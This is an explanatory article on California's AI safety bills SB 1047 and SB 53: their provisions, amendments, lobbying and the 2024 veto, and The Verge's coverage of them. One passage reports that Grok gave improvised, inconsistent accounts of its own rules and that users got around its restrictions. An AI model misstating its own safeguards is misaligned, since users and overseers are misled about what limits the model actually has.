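# Adi Robertson and The Verge on California's AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

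## What Adi Robertson wrote about California's AI safety bills

Adi Robertson is the senior tech and policy editor of The Verge, a US technology news site that covered California's attempts to regulate the most powerful AI models. Her only known bylined work on the first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, is a two-sentence post about the bill's final vote in the state Senate. Colleagues and an outside contributor wrote the site's longer stories about the bill.

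Robertson has covered technology, culture and policy at The Verge since 2011. *Adi Robertson*, an undated biography from Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, describes her as a senior reporter covering tech policy, law, online speech, games and virtual reality. Her author note listed her present title by August 2024.

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced both bills. SB 1047 would have required developers of frontier models to guard against mass casualties and very large damage. Frontier models are among the most capable of their time, and the bills identify them mainly by the computing power used to train them. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He signed Wiener's next attempt, a transparency law called SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The Office of Governor Gavin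 Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, presented the law as a way to build public trust while innovation continued.

A California bill must pass both houses of the legislature, the Senate and the Assembly. If the second house amends it, the first must vote on the amended text. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law unsigned. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house and, as LAist notes, rarely happens.

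SB 1047 began in the Senate, which passed it 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024, according to Economic Security California Action (2024), an advocacy group that welcomed the result. The Assembly passed it 41 to 9 on 28 August. Ghaffary (2024) reported that evening that the bill would return to the Senate for a confirmation vote. The Senate approved it the next day, and Robertson covered that vote.

### The story collection

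The Verge's running page *All the news about SB 1047, California's bid to govern AI* (2024) collects the site's ten items on the bill.

| Date | Byline | Headline | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | Emilia David | California lawmaker proposes regulation of AI models | Wiener's early plan for a bill |
| 3 January 2024 | Emilia David | California senator files bill prohibiting agencies from working with unethical AI companies | SB 892 and SB 893, by another senator, Steve Padilla |
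| 21 August 2024 | Wes Davis | OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress | OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 |
| 28 August 2024 | Wes Davis | California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill | Passage of SB 1047 |
| No printed date | Adi Robertson | SB 1047 has passed the California Senate. | The Senate vote of 29 August |
| 11 September 2024 | Kylie Robison | Will California flip the AI industry on its head? | The dispute over the bill |
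| 11 September 2024 | Garrison Lovely | One of California's most influential unions weighs in on AI safety bill | Letters of support from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups |
| 17 September 2024 | Kylie Robison | California governor signs rules limiting AI actor clones | AB 2602 and AB 1836, on digital copies of performers |
| 24 September 2024 | Garrison Lovely | Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill | An open letter from more than 125 film and television figures |
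| 29 September 2024 | Emma Roth and Wes Davis | California governor vetoes major AI safety bill | The veto |

Two of the ten stories, David's from January and Robison's on actor clones, are about other bills. The other eight are about SB 1047 or the plan that preceded it. Davis worked on three of those, more than anyone else.

The collection contains nothing dated between 3 January and 21 August 2024, a period that covers most of the time the bill was before the legislature. Wiener introduced it in February, the Senate first passed it in May, and an Assembly committee let it through in mid-August with large concessions to the industry. Someone who followed the bill only through this page would have first read about it when OpenAI was already opposing it. The Verge may have run stories in those months without adding them to the page, so the gap is better evidence of what the collection includes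 than of what The Verge covered.

A three-paragraph introduction with no byline appears above the items. It lists Mozilla, OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi as critics of the bill, and the AI company Anthropic and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as more favourable. It also calls the bill's future "hazy" because Newsom had not indicated whether he would sign. The Verge did not revise that passage after the veto, and it still appears directly above the story reporting the veto. Robertson or any of her colleagues could have written the introduction, so it should not be attributed to her.

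### The post on the Senate vote

Robertson reported that the Senate had passed the bill, as most people expected, and that it had "officially cleared every hurdle except a final signature from Governor Gavin Newsom". She gave Newsom's deadline as the end of September.

Robertson's post followed a story by Davis that The Verge published on 28 August as *California State Assembly passes sweeping AI safety bill*. That story originally covered only the Assembly vote and relied on a Reuters report. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) confirms that the Senate voted on Thursday 29 August, and Robertson's post added that vote. The Verge also updated Davis's story to cover both houses and retitled it *California legislature passes sweeping AI safety bill*, but kept the original date, one day before the Senate vote.

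Robertson's two-sentence update left out the vote tally, which was 29 to 9 according to Axios (2024) and the press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. It also didn't mention that the Senate had already passed an earlier version in May, what developers would have to do under the bill, or who supported and opposed it. One phrase is slightly imprecise, since a bill can become law in California without the governor's signature. These limits are ordinary for such a short update, and Davis's story covered the substance. The post reports only the vote and what remained to be done, and makes no argument about the bill.

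### Other signed items, and the question of editing

Only one signed item by Robertson on SB 1047 has turned up, and none on SB 53, later California AI bills or preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Her short posts from the weeks before the Senate vote cover other subjects, including Apple's effect on the funding site Patreon and Meta's closure of CrowdTangle, a tool for researching social media. In the autumn she was posting about age checks for pornography sites and British prosecutions over AI-generated images of child abuse. In April 2026 she and T.C. Sottek published a plain-language version of a manifesto from the data company Palantir (Robertson, 2026).

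Robertson has published hundreds of short posts, and one about either bill from September 2024 or September 2025 could easily have been overlooked.

Robertson's title makes it plausible that she edited some of the SB 1047 coverage, but editors usually get no printed credit. The Verge's masthead from late 2025 lists her at the top of the policy desk, but it dates from a year after the veto and doesn't show who edited which story. Of the five other people with bylines in the collection, only Roth appears on the masthead, as a news writer outside the policy desk.

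Lovely, the contributor best placed to name an editor, described nearly three months of full-time reporting for The Verge and other outlets in *All My Coverage of California AI Safety Bill SB 1047* but did not say who edited any of it. No statement by Robertson about her part in the coverage has surfaced either. It is therefore unknown whether she helped edit or shape these stories.

### How she has covered the risks of AI

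Robertson has written longer work on AI harms, some of it in the month of the Senate vote. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) gives 14 August 2024 as the publication date of her Verge report on a new image generator in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Paying subscribers to Musk's social network X could generate pictures from typed descriptions and post them.

*X's new AI image generator will make anything* describes how Grok responded when The Verge made requests that other services would block. Grok produced a recognisable Donald Trump in a dark uniform with misshapen Iron Cross insignia, and a smiling Barack Obama holding a knife near Joe Biden's throat. It refused only one request, for an image of a naked woman. When asked about its limits, Grok listed rules against violent, deceptive or infringing images. Robertson thought these "probably aren't real rules" but likely-sounding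 text generated on the spot, because Grok gave different policies when asked again. In an update the next day, she added that X users had found ways around Grok's few restrictions.

Robertson compared Grok with other image generators. OpenAI's refused requests for real people and Nazi symbols, and it put an identifying watermark on its images. People could already make almost anything with Stable Diffusion, an open model that users can alter, so Grok's output was not new, but she found it unusual for a chatbot from a major company. The article does not mention SB 1047. Its discussion of regulation is mainly about Europe, where the European Commission was already investigating X and the British regulator Ofcom was preparing to enforce a new online safety law. She wrote that American legislators were still looking for ways to deal with deepfakes, in a country with much broader protections for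 speech.

Robertson also did not mention SB 1047 in the interview she gave to a business radio programme twelve days later, Marketplace's *The loose, undefined guardrails of X's AI image generator* (2024). Asked whether anything about the system worried her, she picked out sexualised images of real people, "almost exclusively women", which their makers use to harass and humiliate. She said this harm had already happened and had led to legal cases, and called the worry that people might believe a fake picture of Trump "a little more abstract". She was comparing two uses of fake images, and the interview did not cover catastrophic harm. Her ranking therefore doesn't show whether she agreed with the critics of SB 1047 who said that the disasters it was meant to prevent were speculative.

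Newton, not Robertson, connected her Grok report to the bill. In *Kill AI Bill*, a column that Sherwood News republished from the newsletter Platformer, Newton used the report to ask whether people should blame an AI for the harm it causes or blame the person who used it. One could be angry with Grok for making the picture or with the user who asked for it. Congress had faced a similar choice in the 1990s and adopted Section 230, which in most cases shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Newton argued that technology companies would like the same shield for AI, but that SB 1047 would put the burden on them instead. Newton concluded that the bill was premature and that national rules would be better.

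The example, a picture of Obama with a knife, fits Newton's question better than it fits the bill, which dealt with far more serious harm. In Lovely's summary, SB 1047 could make a company liable after a disaster with mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if its safeguards had fallen short of industry practice or government standards. In a 2026 post, Robertson returned to responsibility for what AI systems produce. The post reported a German court's early decision that Google is responsible for false statements in its AI search summaries, because these are new statements and not just pointers to other websites. The ruling concerned Google's own search product and has no direct bearing on either California bill.

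She came closest to catastrophic risk in the spring of 2026, when she posted running updates from the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk accused the company of betraying its founding mission as a nonprofit. On 28 April, his first day of testimony, he told the jury that AI "could kill us all", Fortune (2026) reported. During the cross-examination that followed, Robertson described OpenAI's lawyer questioning how much Musk cared about AI safety. The lawyer asked whether Musk had ever posted about AI regulation, and Musk could not say offhand. The lawyer also brought up a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that Musk and xAI were fighting. Robertson's posts on the exchange do not mention SB 1047, though Axios had named Musk among the bill's notable backers in August 2024.

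The computer scientist Stuart Russell took the stand on 4 May. He was Musk's only expert witness on AI technology, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). Robertson first noted the benefits he listed, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, then covered the dangers in a longer post, The Verge's *Individual vs. systemic risk*. Russell's examples of individual risk were algorithmic discrimination, which he called "much more widespread" than people expect, and chatbots that reinforce delusions. His example of systemic risk was large-scale job loss, and he said that computer science students already had trouble finding work.

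OpenAI's side objected that this was speculation, and the judge asked Musk's lawyer to move on. Russell then discussed people who use AI to magnify harm, for instance in cyberattacks. When he mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, the opposing lawyer had the reference struck from the record.

Robertson commented that the testimony amounted to "a generic overview of AI risks" with little bearing on OpenAI, and that it had used up 20 of the 30 minutes set aside for it. The remark was about relevance, though out of context it could pass for impatience with the whole subject. SecurityWeek reported that the judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. Of the risks in that post, AI-assisted cyberattack is the one that clearly overlaps with the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, and Robertson recorded it without comment.

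## SB 1047: what it required and how it was amended

SB 1047 targeted companies that spend more than $100 million on computing for a single AI model. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required them to plan for disasters before training such a model, test it before release and open their safety work to outside auditors. Newsom vetoed the bill, so none of these rules took effect.

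### Which models and which harms

The bill regulated what it called "covered models". A newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer estimated the cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable.

Many companies fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on new data, instead of building their own. If fine-tuning a covered model used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, the result was a separate covered model, and the company that fine-tuned it had the full duties of a developer.

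From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation counts each year. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have risen only with inflation. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi expected computing to be so cheap by then that the dollar amounts would determine what the bill covered. If so, the agency could have narrowed the bill's reach but not widened it.

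Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence
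- other harms of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties". A harm counted only if the model had caused or "materially enabled" it, and information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the harm would still count if a model combined information from obscure virology papers to produce a usable bioweapon, even though each paper was public.

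### What developers had to do

Before training a model, SB 1047 required a developer to protect it against theft and tampering and to write a safety and security protocol, a plan for preventing unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to cover how the company would test the model, how it would allow for later changes to the model, and when it would shut the model down. It also had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was complying. The developer had to publish the protocol and could black out only trade secrets, confidential information and anything that could endanger the public. The attorney general could ask for the full version.

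The developer also had to be able to promptly shut down the training run, the model and any modified copies. This applied only to copies under its control, so a company that let anyone download its model did not need a way to shut down the copies on other people's computers. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an earlier draft had left this unclear because it listed the covered model itself without that limit.

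Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests. It had to put safeguards in place and take steps to make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

The general standard was reasonable care, which Calvin described as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A court would have looked at four factors, none of them decisive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks.

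From 2026 the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, again with limited redactions. A senior executive had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general. The developer had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a serious failure of its controls. An incident counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, which would have excluded ordinary chatbot mistakes.

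Developers and their contractors could not stop employees from reporting violations or unreasonable risks to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner, or punish those who did. This protection also covered warnings about models too small to fall under the rest of the bill. Developers also had to give staff an anonymous internal channel for complaints.

SB 1047 also required operators of very large computing clusters to check the identity of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to ask whether the customer meant to train one.

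### What the attorney general could do, and when

For a first violation, the largest civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for a later one. The attorney general could seek these penalties only for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to qualify as "critical harm", so under the bill's wording a single injury could have been enough. These penalties could apply only to violations from 2026 onwards.

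Other civil penalties could apply even without harm or a threat. A company that broke the whistleblower rules could owe a penalty under the state's Labor Code. Operators of computing clusters that broke the customer-check rules could owe up to $50,000 for a first violation, and auditors could face fines for misconduct. The bill capped total penalties for related violations by an operator or auditor at $10 million.

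The bill let the attorney general ask a judge to order a developer to do something or stop doing it, and did not make this depend on any harm. Brookings was therefore too sweeping when it wrote that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called this power "a vector for overreach". Calvin replied in effect that such orders were already hard to get, since California courts grant them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. A company that never wrote a protocol could have faced a lawsuit before anything went wrong, but not a fine based on its training costs.

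### A worked example

Suppose a company spends $120 million training a model with 2×10^26 operations. This exceeds both limits, so all the developer's duties apply. A first violation that causes harm could cost the company up to $12 million in penalties, and a later one up to $36 million, plus any damages.

A startup then fine-tunes this model for $2 million. At the company's price, that buys about 3.3×10^24 operations, roughly a ninth of the fine-tuning threshold. The startup is not a developer under the bill and has none of a developer's duties, although ordinary negligence law still applies to it. The table shows how the startup's status changes if it spends more at the same price.

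| Startup's spending | Operations | What the startup owes | Status of its version |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 3.3×10^24 | No developer duties | Unclear in the text |
| $12 million | 2×10^25 | No developer duties | A derivative of the company's model, which the company must take into account |
| $20 million | 3.3×10^25 | All the duties of a developer | A covered model in its own right |

The $2 million case is uncertain because of how the bill defines a "covered model derivative", its term for the copies and modified versions that the original developer had to consider. Thezvi read the bill as leaving the original developer responsible for any version fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Taken literally, though, the final definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting slip, because it would exclude the cheapest modifications,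 which can be dangerous. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

The company would still have had reason to worry about the startup's version, because its protocol had to address the risks of later modifications and a disaster that its original model had materially enabled would have counted as critical harm.

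### Before and after August 2024

The bill as it stood on 3 July is available in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The legislature printed amended versions on 19 and 22 August, and the final text differs greatly from the July one.

| | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| State oversight | A new Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No new division; the Government Operations Agency takes over some of its work, under a nine-member board |
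| Annual filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no perjury clause |
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| Penalties based on training cost | Possible for any violation from 2026 | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Court orders | Only after harm or an imminent threat; could include shutting down or deleting a model | No such condition; shutdown and deletion not mentioned |
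| Fine-tuning threshold | 3×10^25 operations | The same, plus a cost above $10 million |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the division | Redacted copy for the public |
| Audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division, a regulator, but still let the Government Operations Agency issue safety guidance. Developers had to consider this guidance but did not have to follow it. The agency also gained the power to write binding rules for audits.

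The perjury penalty probably mattered less than the argument over it. Some opponents warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Brookings answered that perjury requires knowingly making a false statement, and that prosecutors rarely charge it.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered more. Under the July text, "reasonable assurance" expressly did not require full or practical certainty, but Brookings thought it still demanded more than reasonable care. The change therefore probably made the bill less strict. It also made the bill more predictable, because courts have applied reasonable care for centuries.

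The August amendments took away the attorney general's power to seek penalties based on training cost, the office's most expensive sanction, before harm occurred. They also made court orders, a weaker remedy, easier to seek, since the July text had allowed them only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat. Supporters and critics alike described the amendments as narrowing the state's power to act before harm, which is right about the penalties but not about the court orders. Of the penalties, thezvi found it "rather scary" to hold back serious fines until after a catastrophe.

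### What Anthropic asked for

Many of the changes followed a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company said it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made all the changes the letter proposed. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible if a poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe, instead of judging plans in advance. Anthropic had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when it first applied the policy to a product, and it doubted that a state agency would do better with fixed rules.

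In the letter, Anthropic also defended making developers share the blame for what other people do with their models. It argued that AI is different from a laptop because developers can train a model to refuse. Courts would not hold a laptop maker responsible for an attack that a terrorist planned on its machine, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it.

Anthropic wanted the bill to drop the Frontier Model Division, the perjury penalty and a rule that would have made companies publish uniform prices, and all three were removed. The final bill also made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether the company had taken reasonable care, as Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic got most of what it wanted on fine-tuning. It had asked for a threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, and the legislature adopted a flat $10 million.

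Anthropic asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents, and for the removal of the customer checks for computing clusters, but got neither. The legislature eased some of the whistleblower rules for contractors but kept the broad protection that Anthropic had wanted to limit to false statements and breaches of a company's own protocol. The bill also kept the open-ended category of "other grave harms" and the detailed requirements for a protocol's contents, which Anthropic had wanted to leave to each company. In its August letter, Anthropic placed the amended bill about halfway between its own proposal and the original bill. It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, though it wasn't certain.

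### How The Verge's passage story compares

Davis's story in The Verge on the bill's passage listed three precautions companies would have to take before training a model: the ability to shut it down fully, protection against unsafe modifications, and a procedure for testing whether it could cause critical harm. All three are in the bill's final text. The story did not mention the published protocol, the audits, the 72-hour reports, the whistleblower rules or the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

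The Verge correctly reported that the amendments removed the criminal penalties, narrowed the attorney general's powers and changed the Board of Frontier Models. It left out the larger institutional change, the removal of the Frontier Model Division. It also listed Anthropic among the bill's critics, even after an update quoted the company's more favourable August letter.

The story did not make clear which companies the bill covered. It referred to AI companies operating in California and to "a sophisticated foundation model", but gave no figure for cost or computing power. This was the most serious gap, because the story also reported the critics' argument that the bill could hurt small open-source developers, and readers needed the thresholds to judge that argument. The main figure was easy to find. On the day of the Assembly vote, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from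 Senator Scott Wiener's office, gave the threshold as $100 million in training costs. Two weeks later, Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, gave both that figure and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning in one sentence.

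## Lobbying over SB 1047, its passage and Newsom's veto

OpenAI came out against SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly voted on it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Wiener that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier models. Davis (2024) covered the letter for The Verge that evening in *OpenAI exec says California's AI safety bill might slow progress* and reproduced it in full.

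In the letter, OpenAI (2024) treated chemical, biological and nuclear risks as national security matters, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. Kwon argued that states would dilute that expertise if they competed for the few people who have it. He also thought federal rules would serve the United States better against China than a patchwork of state laws. He left narrower matters, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, to the states.

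Kwon warned that the bill could make engineers and entrepreneurs leave California, but Davis reported this as a warning about companies. The warning about companies came from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, whom Kwon quoted with approval. She saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California".

Wiener answered the same evening that the argument "makes no sense" because the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. He also called it a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the threat to leave as "just theater". Wiener's answer covered moving headquarters but not the other half of Lofgren's warning, because a company could have avoided the law by keeping its model out of California. That would have meant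 giving up the world's fifth-largest economy for a company that sells access to its models, but a company that gives its models away would have had less to lose.

Wiener also said that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". Kwon did object to the enforcement role of the attorney general and the Board of Frontier Models, but not to any of the developers' duties. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, which he said would back the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and teach students about AI. None would have required developers to test their models. Wiener said he too would support a federal law, but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology.

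### The other objections

The industry had been fighting the bill for months. Google and Meta had written their own letters, and the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign among investors. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill.

Many opponents said the bill would hurt small companies. Andreessen Horowitz claimed it covered fine-tuning however little it cost. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford, warned that "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would have to predict every use of their models. Brookings called this potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of the bill, since the duties fell only on developers above the cost thresholds. The bill could still have affected small companies indirectly, because they often build on large models. Developers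 of covered models would have had to consider what others might do with them, and some might have released less as a result.

A group of Caltech researchers objected that it was "virtually impossible" for developers to guarantee the safety of every possible use. Brookings agreed that nobody could do this but pointed out that the bill had never required it. Y Combinator helped spread the claim that developers could go to jail for unforeseen misuse, and Wiener replied that "good faith mistakes are not perjury".

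The open-source objection was stronger. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, feared the bill would harm the open-source community, and Li argued that nobody can shut down a model that others have already downloaded. Brookings would not call Li's claim a plain misrepresentation, because the shutdown rule was ambiguous until the August amendments resolved the issue she had raised.

Even after the amendments, open-source developers would have faced some legal risk, because a jury could have found that releasing a dangerous model without restrictions fell short of reasonable care. Brookings noted that ordinary negligence law may already create the same risk. If so, the bill would have changed less than either side suggested.

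Lofgren thought the bill was aimed at the wrong dangers. She told Wiener in a letter of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), that she rarely commented on state legislation. CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's news service, quoted her complaint that the bill favoured "hypothetical existential risks" over proven ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed".

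SB 1047 did not have to cover every AI harm, because the legislature passed more than 40 AI bills that year, including bills on election misinformation and AI-generated child pornography. In KQED's *California Blinks*, Wiener replied that people were already attempting the harms the bill addressed. Lofgren made a stronger argument when she wrote that the science of AI safety was young and that the federal guidance the bill relied on did not yet exist. Developers would have had few settled standards to follow.

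### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day by 30 to 9. These totals come from *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024), published in a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory.

| | Early totals | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly, 28 August | 41–9, then 49–15 | 48–16 |
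| Senate, 29 August | 29–9 | 30–9 |

The early totals came from news reports and press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office. None of them explains the differences, but California legislators can sometimes add or change a vote after the roll call if the result stays the same, which could account for them. A bill needs 41 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, so the first reports probably gave the count when SB 1047 reached a majority. One member switching sides would produce the change from 49–15 to 48–16.

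The Assembly total was also six votes short of the 54 needed to override a veto, while the Senate total was three more than needed.

### September: letters to the governor

With the bill on Newsom's desk, both sides turned to him. His office told The Verge that it didn't "typically comment on pending legislation".

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, supported SB 1047. Hinton wanted "legislation with real teeth" and called the bill a sensible balance between the promise of AI and its risks. Bengio defended it in an opinion article. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who is often called a "godfather" of AI alongside them, opposed it. Elon Musk said it was "a tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024).

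More than 110 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047. They warned that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain and help people attack critical infrastructure. The OpenAI whistleblowers Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders also supported the bill. Anthropic did not endorse it but judged that its benefits "likely outweigh" its costs. That judgment mattered because the company expected to build models the bill would cover.

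Garrison Lovely wrote The Verge's two longer reports on this campaign. On 11 September he reported on letters to Newsom from the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women. The Verge had obtained all three letters and was the first to publish them. SAG-AFTRA cited its members' experience of deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses, and called the bill "a measured first step".

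Lovely acknowledged that SB 1047 did not directly address the groups' main concerns, and he thought they saw strategic value in joining the coalition. The letters are good evidence of how broad the coalition was but little evidence of whether the bill would have worked, since the two women's groups relied on warnings from AI experts.

On 24 September, Lovely (2024) covered the open letter from more than 125 film and television figures in *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. He wrote that several of them had backed Newsom in the 2021 recall election. A person in touch with the signatories told him some felt that Newsom had "played them" by signing two bills on digital copies of performers with great publicity while preparing to veto the larger bill, SB 1047.

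Lovely also reported Newsom's first direct comments on the bill, made at a Salesforce conference the week before. Newsom worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" and said of AI, "This is a space where we dominate". He asked which risks were demonstrable and which hypothetical, and added that he couldn't solve for everything. Lovely concluded that Newsom seemed to be leaning towards a veto.

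Both stories set out the opponents' main arguments but gave far more space to supporters. Lovely had strong views on the bill. The Nation had run his article about it in August under a headline calling it "a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry", and the day after the veto Jacobin published his *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024). His facts are mostly accurate, though The Verge had to correct the 11 September story, which had first listed LeCun as a supporter.

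Kylie Robison's feature, also published on 11 September, explained the dispute to general readers. She wrote that critics saw the bill as a threat to startups, open-source developers and academics, while supporters saw it as a necessary guardrail after years of weak regulation. The Verge recommended the feature to readers just before the deadline in an unsigned post, *Gavin Newsom has four days left to make a call*.

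Robison's opening is misleading about the bill's purpose. She began with AI phone scams and deepfakes used for harassment, then presented SB 1047 as California's attempt to regulate such technology. Almost no scam or deepfake would have come close to the catastrophes the bill called critical harm. Lovely drew this distinction clearly in his Hollywood story.

### What the polls can show

Supporters often cited public opinion. A young supporter of the bill, writing in CalMatters (2024), reported that 82 percent of voters backed its "core provisions" and that 66 percent did not trust technology companies to put AI safety first on their own. The first figure measures support for the pollster's description of those provisions. Few voters would have known the bill itself, and people can favour safety testing in principle but dislike a particular law.

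The bill's opponents also had a poll, which Lovely reported on for The American Prospect under a headline that called it the tech industry's "push poll", meaning a survey worded to steer people towards an answer. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that published an account by anonymous supporters of the bill, also criticised the opponents' poll and described a later one whose wording the two sides had agreed on. A poll with agreed wording is better evidence than either campaign's own, though it cannot show how much voters cared.

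Lovely returned to the subject in The Guardian after the veto. He had analysed years of national polling and found that voters in both parties worried about AI, favoured regulation and did not trust companies to police themselves. That finding is stronger than the 82 percent figure, but it concerns AI regulation in general rather than SB 1047.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected first that it selected models by their cost and computing power, without considering whether they were used in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Colorado had taken the approach he seemed to prefer. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Colorado's law requires developers and users of high-risk systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

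Regulating AI by how it is used makes sense for discrimination, where the risk depends on whether a company uses AI to choose tenants or to sort photographs. It works less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous whatever product it was meant for, and someone could steal it before the company had released any product.

Newsom also feared a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones. This was his best point, since the bill's dollar thresholds would have prevented the state from adding a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. But the natural remedy would have been a wider law. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for doing too little and for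 going too far. Wiener added that the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", which did little to make the public more secure.

The objection about burden was that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large systems and might hold back innovation. In a line-by-line reply, thezvi said it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Brookings argued that existing law already required developers to take reasonable care. Both replies play down the new work the bill required, such as yearly audits. But the safeguards concerned critical harm, not every basic function, and a company that could spend $100 million on computing for one model could probably have afforded them.

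Newsom's last complaint was that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Wiener said it was "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no basis in evidence, and that leading AI experts had helped to write it. This reply is incomplete, because expert support is not the analysis that Newsom asked for. Wiener was more persuasive when he said that he would have welcomed the governor's criticism while the legislature could still amend the bill.

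Newsom did not accept OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that he disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The same day, he enlisted a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state.

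Critics attributed the veto to lobbying. In Jacobin, Lovely blamed an industry pressure campaign. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor, as a lobbyist. These ties show that the bill's opponents had access to Newsom, but they don't establish why he vetoed it. He may have been persuaded on the merits, which would be consistent with his public worries about open source and California's dominance.

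### The Verge's account of the veto

In The Verge's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*, Emma Roth and Wes Davis listed three of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047: the burden on AI companies, California's lead in the field and the possibility that the bill was too broad.

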